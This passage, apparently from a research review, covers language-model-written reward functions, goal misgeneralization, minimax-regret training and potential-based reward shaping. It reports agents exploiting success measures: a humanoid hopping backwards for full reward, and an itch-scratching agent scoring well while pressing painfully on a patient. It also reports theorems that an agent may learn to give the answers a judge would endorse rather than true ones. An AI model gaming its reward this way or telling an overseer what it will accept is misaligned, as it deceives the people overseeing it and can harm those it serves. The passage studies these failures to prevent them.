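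*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 without a search of this kind. An expert wrote a compact summary of the objects and functions in the environment. GPT-4 then wrote a reward from the summary and a one-sentence instruction, and revised the code only if it failed to run. Agents trained on these rewards roughly matched or beat agents trained on expert-written ones on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, including four on which they did better. The team also asked GPT-4 for rewards for six movements that had no expert reward, such as a back flip, and judged from videos that the agents succeeded in 94 to 100 per cent of attempts.

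Because the winner here was not chosen using a success measure, this is the better evidence of what GPT-4 could make of an instruction by itself. GPT-4 was roughly as good as an expert, with help from the expert's summary. In 2025, Klissarov and colleagues compared several ways of getting rewards from language models. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) reports that they found reward code matched the true objective better than embedding similarity did, but depended on a useful symbolic description of the environment.

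### What the human rewards were

The human rewards in both comparisons came with the benchmarks, and reinforcement learning researchers had written them. Both teams also used learning algorithm settings that worked well with the human rewards, so the comparisons did not put them at a disadvantage. But research on how experts write rewards suggests that expert-written rewards are a low standard for capturing intent.

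Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts, and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports a similar pattern in self-driving research, where researchers on all eight projects that described their process had adjusted the reward by hand until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy.

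Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in a simple grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. The experts chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and the reward for each combination of hunger and thirst.

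Booth and colleagues found that 53 per cent of experts wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they wanted. The experts tended to grade how good each situation was, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time. Suppose, as an invented example, that a designer gives 1 point for a step when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it is only hungry, and −1 when it is both. This ranking is sensible, but if the food and water are six moves apart, an agent that eats until it becomes thirsty and then fetches water averages at most about 0.33 points a step. An agent that stands at the water and drinks on every step, never eating, averages at least 0.35.

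Booth and colleagues also found that 68 per cent of the experts had overfit their rewards. They call a reward overfit if it beats another reward in the setting where the designer tuned it but does worse than that reward across a wider range of algorithms and settings. In separate simulations, the ranking of reward functions under one algorithm or setting did little to predict their ranking under another.

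So a reward written by a language model could beat the human one and still express the designer's intent badly. Eureka also automates the same trial and error, with far more trials than a person would have patience for, and may overfit in the same way. Ma and colleagues trained policies on every final reward with the same algorithm and settings as in the search, so their main results do not show whether the generated rewards would keep their lead with a different algorithm or settings.

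### What the success measure contributes

Generated rewards for the same task vary widely. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes many of these systems in a common framework called BIRD. In one round of the paper's version of Eureka, the model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button, all from the same description. The best one trained an agent that succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the worst trained one that never did. The human-written success measure distinguished the good rewards from the bad ones.

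Selection of this kind can make an unreliable writer look reliable. If only one candidate in ten were good, and the candidates were independent, a batch of 16 would include at least one good one 81 per cent of the time, and five batches would more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Ma and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On average, Eureka's best rewards were worse than the human ones in the first round and overtook them only in later rounds, after repeated selection and feedback.

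This fits how Ma and colleagues define the problem. They assume that a correct reward, F, already exists but may be hard to learn from because it gives so little feedback. The aim is to find a reward that is easier to learn from and leads to a high F. The intent that the search can enforce is therefore mostly what a person has put into F. In some of their tasks, F captured less than the task description asked for.

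| Task | What the description asked for | What the success measure checked |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Run as fast as possible | Progress since the previous step |
| Franka cabinet | Open the cabinet door | Whether the door was open past a set point |
| Kettle | Pour water from the kettle into the bucket | Whether the spout was within 0.05 of the bucket |
| Grasp and place | Pick up the object and put it in the bucket | Whether the object was within 0.2 of the bucket |

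A robot that held a full kettle next to the bucket would pass the third test. One description even appears to contradict its measure. The task DoorCloseInward is described as opening a closed door, but the robot succeeds only if the "door handle" distance is below 0.5. If that distance is the gap between the handles of a pair of doors, the robot succeeds by closing them, and a reward that followed the description would score worse than one that ignored it.

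Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not fully match human intent. In another experiment, they replaced the automatic report with plain-language comments from a person watching the humanoid run. They then showed 20 people videos of the resulting agent and of the agent trained on Eureka's original best reward. A large majority preferred the agent trained with human comments, although it ran slightly slower and did worse by the official measure.

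Xie and colleagues found a similar gap in the wording of an instruction. They asked for a four-legged robot to lie down but did not say which way its body should face, and the robot trained on GPT-4's reward lay down the wrong way up. After a user specified the direction, the next reward produced the right pose.

### Replacing the success measure with a model

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make the search account for more of the instruction. Their system, RDA, has GPT-5 split the instruction into subtasks and use videos of each trained agent to score how well it completed each subtask. RDA uses the scores to pick the winning reward and GPT-5's explanations of them to guide the next revision.

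One instruction told a humanoid robot to walk behind a package, keep in contact with it and push it gently to a target. Given the same instruction and the same language model, RDA produced an agent that pushed the package, while Eureka produced one that threw it. The thrown package still reached the target, so selecting rewards by whether the package arrived gave no basis for rejecting Eureka's.

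Across four humanoid tasks, both systems had similar success rates, well above those of agents trained on human-written rewards. GPT-4.1, another vision-language model, rated videos of the agents and found that RDA's followed the instructions more closely. This comparison gives RDA an advantage, because RDA selects agents using a similar model's judgments of their videos.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) proposes that the language model write the success measure too, because other systems still need a person to define success. This reduces the work, but it also removes the only part of the process that directly expressed what a person wanted.

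The best comparison comes from the BIRD researchers, who built two nearly identical systems that both used Claude Opus 5 to write rewards. One ranked candidates with a human-written measure supplied by the benchmark, and the other used a vision-language model's ratings of sampled frames. Across 21 tasks, the first system came first overall and the second came second, ahead of all six published methods. The researchers had chosen the second system's design by its benchmark scores on four of the tasks, but the order stayed the same when they left those out. A model can apparently choose between rewards well, though less well than a human-written measure.

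However, the model's ratings were least accurate for high-scoring agents. They differed from the benchmark score by an average of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly double the gap for weaker agents. Human raters were off by about 0.23 for both groups. A search that relies on the model would therefore be least reliable at distinguishing good agents from very good ones.

The benchmark scores also had problems. Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips for whether the agent had completed the task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark on tabletop tasks (0.78), but poorly on tasks where a robot assists a patient (0.36) or a humanoid walks or crawls (0.26). On the humanoid tasks, nine of the 67 agents earned more than three quarters of the available reward, and the raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. The researchers then programmed a humanoid to hop while facing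 backwards, and it earned about as much reward.

One agent, trained to scratch a patient's itch, scored well on the benchmark's reward while pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The benchmark is not wrong in all of these disagreements, since contact force is hard to judge from a video. The sample is small, and the raters knew the purpose of the study. But these limitations do not easily explain the hopping robot. The search had been selecting on a measure that people wrote, and that measure could be exploited, as the boat race score could.

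The BIRD researchers also used EPIC distance, the measure of reward disagreement described earlier, to compare generated rewards with the benchmarks' human-written ones. On ten tabletop tasks, three of the four systems produced rewards at a distance of about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. The distance did not shrink as the search went on, and rewards closer to the human one did not produce better agents. This suggests that the later rounds mostly made the rewards easier to learn from.

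### Where the agents were tested

Ma and colleagues calculated F from checkpoints of each agent during training, in the same simulated environments. The BIRD researchers did the same on most of their tasks, pausing training at regular intervals to score the agent. A search like this cannot distinguish between two rewards that differ only in situations the agent never trains in. Suppose a cabinet always stands in the same place. One candidate rewards the robot for moving its hand towards the handle, and another for moving it towards the fixed coordinates where the handle is. Agents trained on either reward open the door and get the same score, so the search could keep either one. If someone moved the cabinet and trained a new agent, the second reward would be wrong.

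Rewards written by people have the same weakness. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observed that designers make sure a reward works in the training scenarios they think of, but the agent will inevitably meet others. They proposed treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the scenarios it was written for. The selected Eureka reward is also evidence of this kind, to be interpreted in light of the scenarios in which the search scored its agents.

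A few tests have been run outside the simulator. Xie and colleagues transferred their trained agents to a real robot arm of the type they had simulated, and it picked up and stacked cubes after minor calibration. In DrEureka, a follow-up to Eureka, the language model also chooses how much to vary the simulated physics during training, and the researchers compared the resulting policies on a real robot. These tests show that a skill can still work when the physics and sensors change, but they don't show whether the agent learned the intended goal or a proxy for it.

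Language models can therefore write rewards that train agents to score higher on a human-written success measure than expert-written rewards do, if that measure is used to select the rewards and the agents are tested in the situations they trained in. Without such a measure, GPT-4 wrote rewards that were about as good as an expert's on most of the tasks Xie and colleagues tried. Newer systems can replace much of the measure with a model's judgement of videos. None of these comparisons tested whether the trained agents would still pursue the intended goal when pursuing a proxy would lead to a different outcome.

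## Why can an accurate reward still teach the wrong goal?

A reward function can influence an agent only through the numbers it returns during training. If an exact formula and a pretrained model return the same numbers for everything that happens in training, the agent can't learn different things from them. Accuracy alone therefore can't show that pretrained rewards fix the goals agents learn. A pretrained reward could still make a difference if it returned different numbers for something that happens in training.

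### Swapping one reward for another

Suppose two agents are trained on CoinRun levels in which the coin is always at the far right. One receives the game's own reward of 10 for touching the coin. The other receives 10 when a vision-language model detects from the screen that the agent has the coin. Both runs use the same algorithm, starting network and random seed (the number that fixes every random choice in a run). Suppose also that the model's detections are always correct, so the two rewards agree on every transition in training, where a transition consists of a situation, an action and the situation that follows.

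Let θₖ be the network's weights after k updates, and Dₖ the batch of experience that the agent gathers with those weights. Training repeats two operations:

Dₖ = collect(θₖ, seed)

θₖ₊₁ = update(θₖ, Dₖ, rewards for Dₖ, seed)

Both agents start with the same weights, θ₀. The random choices are also the same, so the agents play the same levels, take the same actions and collect the same first batch, D₀. The rewards for D₀ are the same too, so both runs make the same update and arrive at the same θ₁. Every later batch and update matches for the same reason, so the two runs end with identical weights and therefore the same policy. If one agent runs past a coin in the middle of a level, the other does too.

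The vision-language model might have scored that level perfectly, but its score is not used in the calculation because no batch contained a transition from the level.

For the argument to hold, the transitions "in training" must cover every one whose reward the algorithm uses, including old experience it replays and steps it simulates. Results also differ between random seeds and because of small variations introduced by hardware, so the argument applies to the whole range of results. An agent is equally likely to end up seeking the coin with either reward.

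This leaves two ways for a pretrained reward to change the goal an agent learns. It can score the training situations differently from the exact reward, for example by giving credit for getting closer to the coin, or by making mistakes. It can also let the designer train the agent in situations for which nobody could write a reward before. Then the extra situations change the goal, and an exact reward for them would have had the same effect.

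Real pretrained rewards are never this accurate, so the two researchers' agents would differ somewhat in practice. But the perfect model is the best case for the claim that pretrained rewards fix the goals agents learn. If perfect accuracy on the training levels doesn't improve the learned goal, smaller improvements in accuracy can't be relied on to fix it either.

### When training cannot separate two goals

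*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026) formally defines goal-environment ambiguity, the situation in which an accurate reward can still teach the wrong goal. A training environment with a set S of training distributions is ambiguous between the designer's training objective U and another objective Ũ if the two have exactly the same set of optimal policies on every distribution in S. For example, a maze whose cheese is always in the top-left corner is ambiguous between "get to the cheese" and "get to the corner", because the shortest path to one is the shortest path to the other.

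The definition of ambiguity covers only training, so ambiguity can be harmless. It becomes a problem when Ũ also diverges substantially from U, which means that in some other distribution every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly on U. The paper proves that if both conditions hold, and the training method may output any agent that is optimal on the training distributions, then it may output one that misgeneralizes its goal. The proof takes an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for U on the training distributions, so the training method may output it. In the distribution where the objectives diverge, the agent competently pursues Ũ and does very badly on U.

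This result applies more widely than the swapping argument, since the two objectives only have to favour the same policies, not return the same numbers. But its conclusion is weaker, because it shows only that training could produce the wrong agent.

The paper is mainly about training an AI system to answer questions honestly when a fallible judge rewards the answers, but two of its theorems are relevant to pretrained judges. In the first, the judge makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Under the paper's assumptions, every agent that is optimal for the training reward will give the answers the judge would endorse, even where they are false. In the second, the judge makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The agent may still learn to give the answers the judge would endorse rather than the true ones, because the two are the same in training.

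The paper's example is an agent that learns to label code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer supplies the training labels, and all of them are right. The agent might learn to recognise correct code, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies are optimal in training, and they differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. Removing a judge's predictable mistakes from training is therefore worthwhile, because the agent is no longer certain to learn the wrong goal, but it still might.

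### A thousand mazes

The two goals are exactly ambiguous only if no training situation separates them, but more often a few situations do. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case using a mouse that searches a maze for cheese.

Suppose a mouse trains in 1,000 mazes, with the cheese in the top-left corner in 980 of them and elsewhere in the other 20. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that it can always reach the cheese, that delay doesn't reduce the reward, and that a mouse heading for the corner never runs into cheese on the way. One policy always goes to the corner and another always goes to the cheese. In deployment, the cheese is away from the corner in 900 of another 1,000 mazes.

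| Policy | Average score in training | Average score in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 980 / 1,000 = 0.98 | 100 / 1,000 = 0.10 |
| Goes to the cheese | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a perfect judge replaced the programmed reward, it would give the corner-seeking mouse 1 in each of the 980 mazes and 0 in each of the other 20, so the training score would still be 0.98. In deployment, the mouse would still find the cheese in 100 of 1,000 mazes.

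In training, the wrong policy, which ignores the cheese in every maze where it matters, earns only 0.02 less reward on average than the right one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step in their experiments, so a mouse that reached the cheese 20 steps late in every maze would also lose about 0.02.

The general version uses the word level for one particular maze, or more broadly one configuration of the environment. Let V(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ under the intended goal, where the return is the total discounted reward. Let Ṽ(π; θ) be the same quantity under a proxy goal, and V*(θ) the highest return under the intended goal that any policy could achieve in that level. For a distribution Λ over levels, V(π; Λ) and V*(Λ) are the averages. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define two types of level:

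- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that maximises Ṽ(π; θ) also achieves V*(θ).
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that maximises Ṽ(π; θ) has V(π; θ) < V*(θ) − C.

These definitions treat the proxy and the intended goal differently because what matters is whether training in a level would ever penalise pursuing the proxy. Training in a distinguishing level penalises at least some policies that pursue the proxy perfectly, while training in a non-distinguishing level never penalises pursuing it.

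Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, with the rest non-distinguishing in both cases. The dangerous case is an α close to 0 and a β close to 1. Real training also stops short of perfection, and the team models this by supposing that it finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. Their first theorem concerns this standard objective, which they call maximum expected value. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, then there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies both of these conditions:

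V(π; Λ_train) ≥ V*(Λ_train) − ε

V(π; Λ_deploy) < V*(Λ_deploy) − βC

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, so its average training loss is at most α, which is no more than ε. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of the levels. In the example, α is 0.02, β is 0.9 and C can be any number below 1. The corner-seeking mouse loses 0.02 on average in training and 0.90 in deployment. A training process that accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best score could produce this mouse.

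### Possible is not inevitable

The theorem shows that training might find a bad policy. Training might also find the cheese-seeking policy, which scores higher. The theorem does not show which of the two a training run would produce, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they characterise only the possibility of the failure.

There is good evidence that the 2 per cent share used in the example can prevent the failure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that the same share prevented it in CoinRun. A critic could say that goal misgeneralization comes mostly from training sets with no variety, and that a little variety removes it.

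Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with three kinds of small maze. They trained agents with domain randomization, the standard method, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested each agent separately on ordinary and distinguishing levels.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed for the agents to generalize correctly |
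|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese placed anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents did well in ordinary levels but competently pursued the proxy in levels that distinguished it from the intended goal. In the maze with cheese in the corner, the 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun would have been too little. The reply is therefore right that misgeneralization isn't inevitable, but no share is safe in general, because the threshold differed by a factor of about ten between two mazes that look almost the same.

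Much of the difference comes from inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to arrive at some solutions instead of others when several fit the training data about equally well. The dish maze shows this clearly. The agent observes a stack of grids, with one each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese, and several identical grids that all mark the dish's position. The main experiments used six of these copies. The team varied the number while keeping the reward and the kinds of level the same. With a single copy, domain randomization was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare. Extra copies added no information about the maze, but they made agents trained with domain randomization much more likely to go for the dish.

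A simplified model suggests why. Suppose six grids mark the dish's position and one marks the cheese's. The agent scores each square by adding the weights of the grids that mark something there, and all the weights start at 0. While the cheese and the dish share a square, every success raises all seven weights equally. If the designer separates the objects once each weight reaches 1, the dish's square scores 6 and the cheese's square scores 1, so the agent goes to the dish. With only one grid for the dish, the two squares would tie, and a few levels with the objects apart could be enough to break the tie.

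Camera images have their own imbalances, even though nobody would copy an object six times in one. Brown and Young, for instance, found that an object's shape tended to guide their agents' choices more than its colour did.

Longer training helped somewhat. In the dish maze with 1 distinguishing level in 1,000, agents trained with domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, since more training should bring the policy closer to the best score and so reduce ε. The benefit shrank when distinguishing levels were rarer, and even after 1.5 billion steps these agents were less robust than most of the alternatives were after 200 million.

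The reply does little to support the second claim, though. Whether the mouse learns to seek the cheese or the corner depends on the levels, the network, the algorithm and the length of training, which are the same for both agents in the swapping argument. If the inductive bias happens to favour the cheese, an agent trained on the programmed reward will also learn to seek the cheese, so that goal isn't due to the pretrained reward.

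### Choosing levels by regret

If rare levels are the ones that matter, the obvious remedy is to train on them more. The difficulty is that the designer may not know which levels they are, or even what the proxy goal is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to find them using regret, which is the gap between what a policy achieves in a level and the best that any policy could achieve there:

G(π; θ) = V*(θ) − V(π; θ)

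The corner-seeking mouse has an average regret of 0.02 across the training mazes, but its regret is 0 in 980 of them and 1 in the other 20. A program that searched for the mazes with the highest regret would find those 20 without any information about corners.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) proposed training agents in this way. One program, called the adversary, keeps changing the distribution of levels to make the agent's regret as high as possible, while the agent learns to do well on whatever levels it gets. The objective is minimax expected regret, in which the agent's policy should minimise the regret that the worst possible distribution of levels would give it:

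min over π of [ max over Λ of G(π; Λ) ]

The second theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues is that any policy within ε of this minimum also satisfies

V(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ V*(Λ_deploy) − ε

for every deployment distribution over the same set of levels. The proof is short. The theorem assumes that the policy observes the whole level, so there is a single policy that does the best possible thing in every level and has no regret anywhere. The minimum is therefore 0. A policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels, and deployment is one of those distributions. The theorem doesn't depend on α, the share of distinguishing levels that the designer's own distribution happens to contain. The team also proves a converse, that a policy within ε of optimal under every possible distribution must be within ε of the minimum.

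The adversary needs to maximise regret rather than minimise the agent's score, because an adversary that minimises the score can choose mazes in which nobody could reach the cheese. These unsolvable mazes have zero regret, since the agent's score and the best possible score are both 0. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a score-minimising adversary in the corner maze, unsolvable mazes made up about 80 per cent of its collection for most training distributions, compared with about 18 per cent of the ordinary mazes with cheese in the corner. The resulting agents failed even in ordinary levels.

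The guarantee weakens if the agent can't observe everything relevant. Suppose two mazes look identical to the mouse, with the cheese down the left branch in one and the right branch in the other, and there is time to try only one branch. Choosing at random minimizes the mouse's worst-case regret, which is then 0.5. A policy that chooses at random here satisfies the objective as long as its regret in other mazes is at most 0.5, even if it ignores the cheese and heads for the corner half the time in ordinary mazes. The team's version of the theorem for this setting adds a term to ε that measures this slack. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that training can stall for a similar reason. Once the agent has reached its regret limit, the adversary keeps choosing levels where regret cannot fall further, even though the agent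 could still improve in others. Their refined objective lets learning continue. Robots that work from cameras rarely observe everything relevant, so this limitation would probably matter outside grid mazes.

### What the regret-based methods achieved

No practical method finds the exact minimax policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximations, which both keep a collection of up to 4,096 high-regret levels and train the agent on them. The first, robust prioritized level replay, can only collect levels that the ordinary level generator has produced. The second, ACCEL, also makes random edits to levels in its collection, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. In the main experiments, these edits could create new distinguishing levels only from existing ones.

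Each method also needs an estimate of regret, which depends on the best possible score in a level. The team tried both calculating this score exactly, by solving each maze with a graph algorithm, and using the highest score that any version of the agent had achieved in that level. The second estimate is closer to what a designer would have in a more complicated environment.

In the cheese-in-the-corner environment, both methods produced robust agents when 1 per cent of the generated levels were distinguishing, while domain randomization needed 10 per cent. ACCEL with the exact calculation was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. At that lowest share, domain randomization would show the agent only about 16 distinguishing levels in a run of 200 million steps, which covers about 6,100 batches of 256 levels under the team's settings. ACCEL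 can fill its collection with variations on a few such levels.

The results also depended on how the method chose levels and estimated regret. Level replay with the estimated best score was the least robust of the regret-based combinations. Every method except ACCEL with the exact calculation failed when the share of distinguishing levels was too low. In the keys and chests environment, ACCEL with the estimated best score did worse than domain randomization. Agents rarely reach a high score in levels with few chests, so the highest score on record is too low there, and the method underestimates the regret in the levels it should be choosing. Regret-based training also took about twice as long, roughly 80 minutes a run in the two cheese environments, compared with 40.

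Another experiment is more relevant to pretrained rewards. In it, ACCEL could edit levels by moving the cheese to a random place or changing the numbers of keys and chests. With these edits, it produced agents that generalized correctly even when the original level generator produced no distinguishing levels. The reward rule stayed the same, but the agents learned a different goal because they trained on different levels, which is the second of the two routes that the swapping argument leaves open.

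### The reward has to be right where it is rarely tested

These results depend on the designer being able to train the agent in distinguishing levels once the adversary has found them, which is easy in a simulator but often difficult elsewhere. They also depend on the reward being reliable in those levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in such unusual cases. In their mazes, a programmed rule checked whether the mouse had reached the cheese, so the reward was always right.

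With a pretrained judge, the second assumption is doubtful, and average accuracy is weak evidence of whether it holds. Three hypothetical judges for the 1,000 training mazes illustrate this. The first is perfect. The second misses one success in ten, at random, across all the mazes. The third is perfect except that, in the 20 mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, it also accepts a mouse sitting in the empty corner.

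| Judge | Score for going to the corner | Score for going to the cheese | Gap in favour of the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Misses 10% of successes at random | 0.882 | 0.90 | 0.018 |
| Also accepts the empty corner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

When scoring the corner-seeking mouse, the second judge is wrong in about 10 per cent of the mazes and the third in only 2 per cent. Yet the second judge's rewards still favour the cheese, while the third's give the mouse no reason to prefer it. A vision-language model could plausibly make the third judge's mistake if it worked from a description written for mazes with the cheese in the corner.

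A regret-based adversary could make such errors worse. If the reward comes from a judge, the second theorem guarantees good behaviour as scored by the judge, which may differ from what the designer wants. The formula for estimated regret suggests two more problems. Suppose the judge once gives a mouse a score of 1 in a maze where the cheese is walled off. The highest score for that maze is now 1 while the agent's current average is close to 0, so the maze appears to have very high regret and the adversary keeps choosing it. Or suppose the judge always gives a score of 0 when the cheese is in a certain part of the maze, even if the mouse reaches it. The estimated regret for those mazes is then 0, so the adversary drops them, even though they might be the ones where the cheese is away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test either case.

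Hand-written rewards can also fail in unfamiliar situations. A pretrained judge might do better in an unfamiliar maze because it can apply a general notion of reaching the cheese to a layout that nobody planned for. It would then help shape the learned goal by making such levels usable for training, and a maze experiment discussed later tested language-model feedback for this purpose. Before relying on such a judge, a designer would need to measure its accuracy separately on distinguishing levels, by showing it both a mouse at the displaced cheese and a mouse in the empty corner. None of the reward benchmarks described so far reports this measurement.

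## Can a helper term in the reward become the agent's goal?

Reward functions written by language models usually add up several terms. A function for opening a drawer might reward the robot for bringing its gripper near the handle, pulling the drawer out and moving smoothly. Often only one term measures the task, and the others are shaping terms, which guide the agent before it first succeeds.

Without shaping terms, an untrained agent may never succeed by chance and so have nothing to learn from. But the agent could learn any shaping term as a proxy goal. The CoinRun agents learned to go right without being directly rewarded for it, so a term that does reward going right seems even more likely to become the goal.

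### The same behaviour, two diagnoses

In a hypothetical platform level 64 tiles long, the agent starts at the left edge. It gets a reward of 0.1 for every tile it moves right and a larger reward for reaching the coin, which ends the level. In training, the coin is always at the far right. In a test level, the coin is on tile 20, and the agent jumps over it and runs to the end. For simplicity, the example assumes that the agent never turns back and that later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

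| Value of the coin | Training level: take the coin at tile 64 | Test level: take the coin at tile 20 | Test level: run past the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4 + 10 = 16.4 | 2.0 + 10 = 12.0 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 6.4 + 3 = 9.4 | 2.0 + 3 = 5.0 | 6.4 |

If the coin is worth 10, the agent earns 5.6 less by running past it than by taking it, so the agent has misgeneralized its goal. If the coin is worth 3, running past it earns 1.4 more, so the fault is in the reward. The agent's behaviour looks the same in both cases.

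The two faults need different fixes. Varying the coin's position across training levels would help when the coin is worth 10, because the agent would lose reward in every level where it ran past the coin. When the coin is worth 3, the agent would learn from those levels to skip any coin before tile 34, since the bonus for the remaining tiles is worth more. The designer would have to raise the coin's value or change the bonus.

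Even when the coin is worth 10, the bonus does some harm. Suppose 2 per cent of the training levels have the coin on tile 20 and the rest have it at the far right. Without the bonus, an agent that always takes the coin averages 10 and one that always runs to the end averages 9.8. The bonus shrinks this gap from 0.2 to 0.112. By Abdel Sadek and colleagues' argument about mazes, a smaller gap makes it easier for training to stop at the wrong policy.

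### A bonus that cannot change the best policy

The bonus has a worse flaw if the agent can turn back, because pacing left and right earns 0.1 on every step to the right for as long as the level lasts. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle, which they rewarded for driving towards a goal but did not punish for driving away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account that the bicycle drove in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

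Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which gives every situation a number, usually higher when the agent is closer to success. On each step from situation s to situation s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When γ is 1, moving back costs exactly what moving forward paid.

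To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the bonuses over an episode that passes through situations s₀, s₁ and so on to s_T. The reward at each step is discounted once more than the one before, so the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)]

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), which cancel. Every other situation between the start and the end cancels in the same way, and the sum collapses like a telescope to

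γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because it has not acted yet. If the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends, the added rewards total −Φ(s₀) for every policy, so the policies' ranking stays the same. In a task that never ends, the last term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other kind of added reward preserves the best policies in every environment.

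The 64-tile level shows why the condition on endings matters. Let the potential be 0.1 times the tile number and γ be 1. Pacing now earns nothing. But if the potential is still 2.0 when the coin ends the level at tile 20, taking a coin worth 3 gives 5.0, less than the 6.4 for running past it. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains Grześ's 2017 proposal that the potential should be 0 in every final situation. The agent then loses 2.0 when it takes the coin, or 6.4 when time runs out at the end of the level, so taking the coin gives 3 and running past it gives 0, as the designer wanted.

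Many ordinary shaping terms do not have this form. For example, a term equal to minus the distance to the handle is added again on every step the robot stays near the handle, and those amounts do not cancel.

### Why the guarantee does not settle the goal

In the training levels with the coin at the far right, "take the coin" and "run to the end" are both optimal. A potential-based bonus adds the same amount to each, so both remain optimal, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to learn one rather than the other. In the mixture with 2 per cent of coins on tile 20, the gap between the two policies goes back to 0.2. The bonus no longer hides the gap, but it doesn't increase it either.

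The bonus can still affect which policy the agent learns. Q-learning is an algorithm that keeps a table estimating the future reward of each action in each situation. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that adding a potential-based bonus produces the same updates to this table as leaving the reward alone and raising the starting estimates by Φ. An agent that chooses actions by comparing the estimates behaves identically either way. If several policies earn the same reward, the potential could therefore determine which one the agent learns by changing where learning starts.

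With a potential that rises to the right, the agent would learn to run right early, perhaps before it had touched many coins. A neural network might then carry the habit into new levels. Basing the potential on closeness to the coin would not prevent this if the coin is always on tile 64, because "0.1 times the tile number" and "6.4 minus 0.1 times the distance to the coin" are then the same number in every training situation. By the swapping argument, the agent would learn the same thing from either, even though the second better describes the designer's intent.

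It is uncertain how much the head start matters in practice. Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 theorem extends the 1999 result to potentials that change during training, but Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that it does not determine the path a learner takes in a limited time. Bahrpeyma also warns against assuming that Wiewiora's result holds for neural networks. Langosco and colleagues left open which proxy goals agents are most likely to learn. Brown and Young's agents did keep some preference from an earlier stage of training, so a lasting effect is plausible.

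### Using a vision-language model's preferences as the potential

Müller and Kudenko used this theory to make a pretrained judge less dangerous. As in the method of Wang and colleagues, a vision-language model compares pairs of frames and a network r learns from its answers. Müller and Kudenko do not pay the agent r directly, but turn it into a potential:

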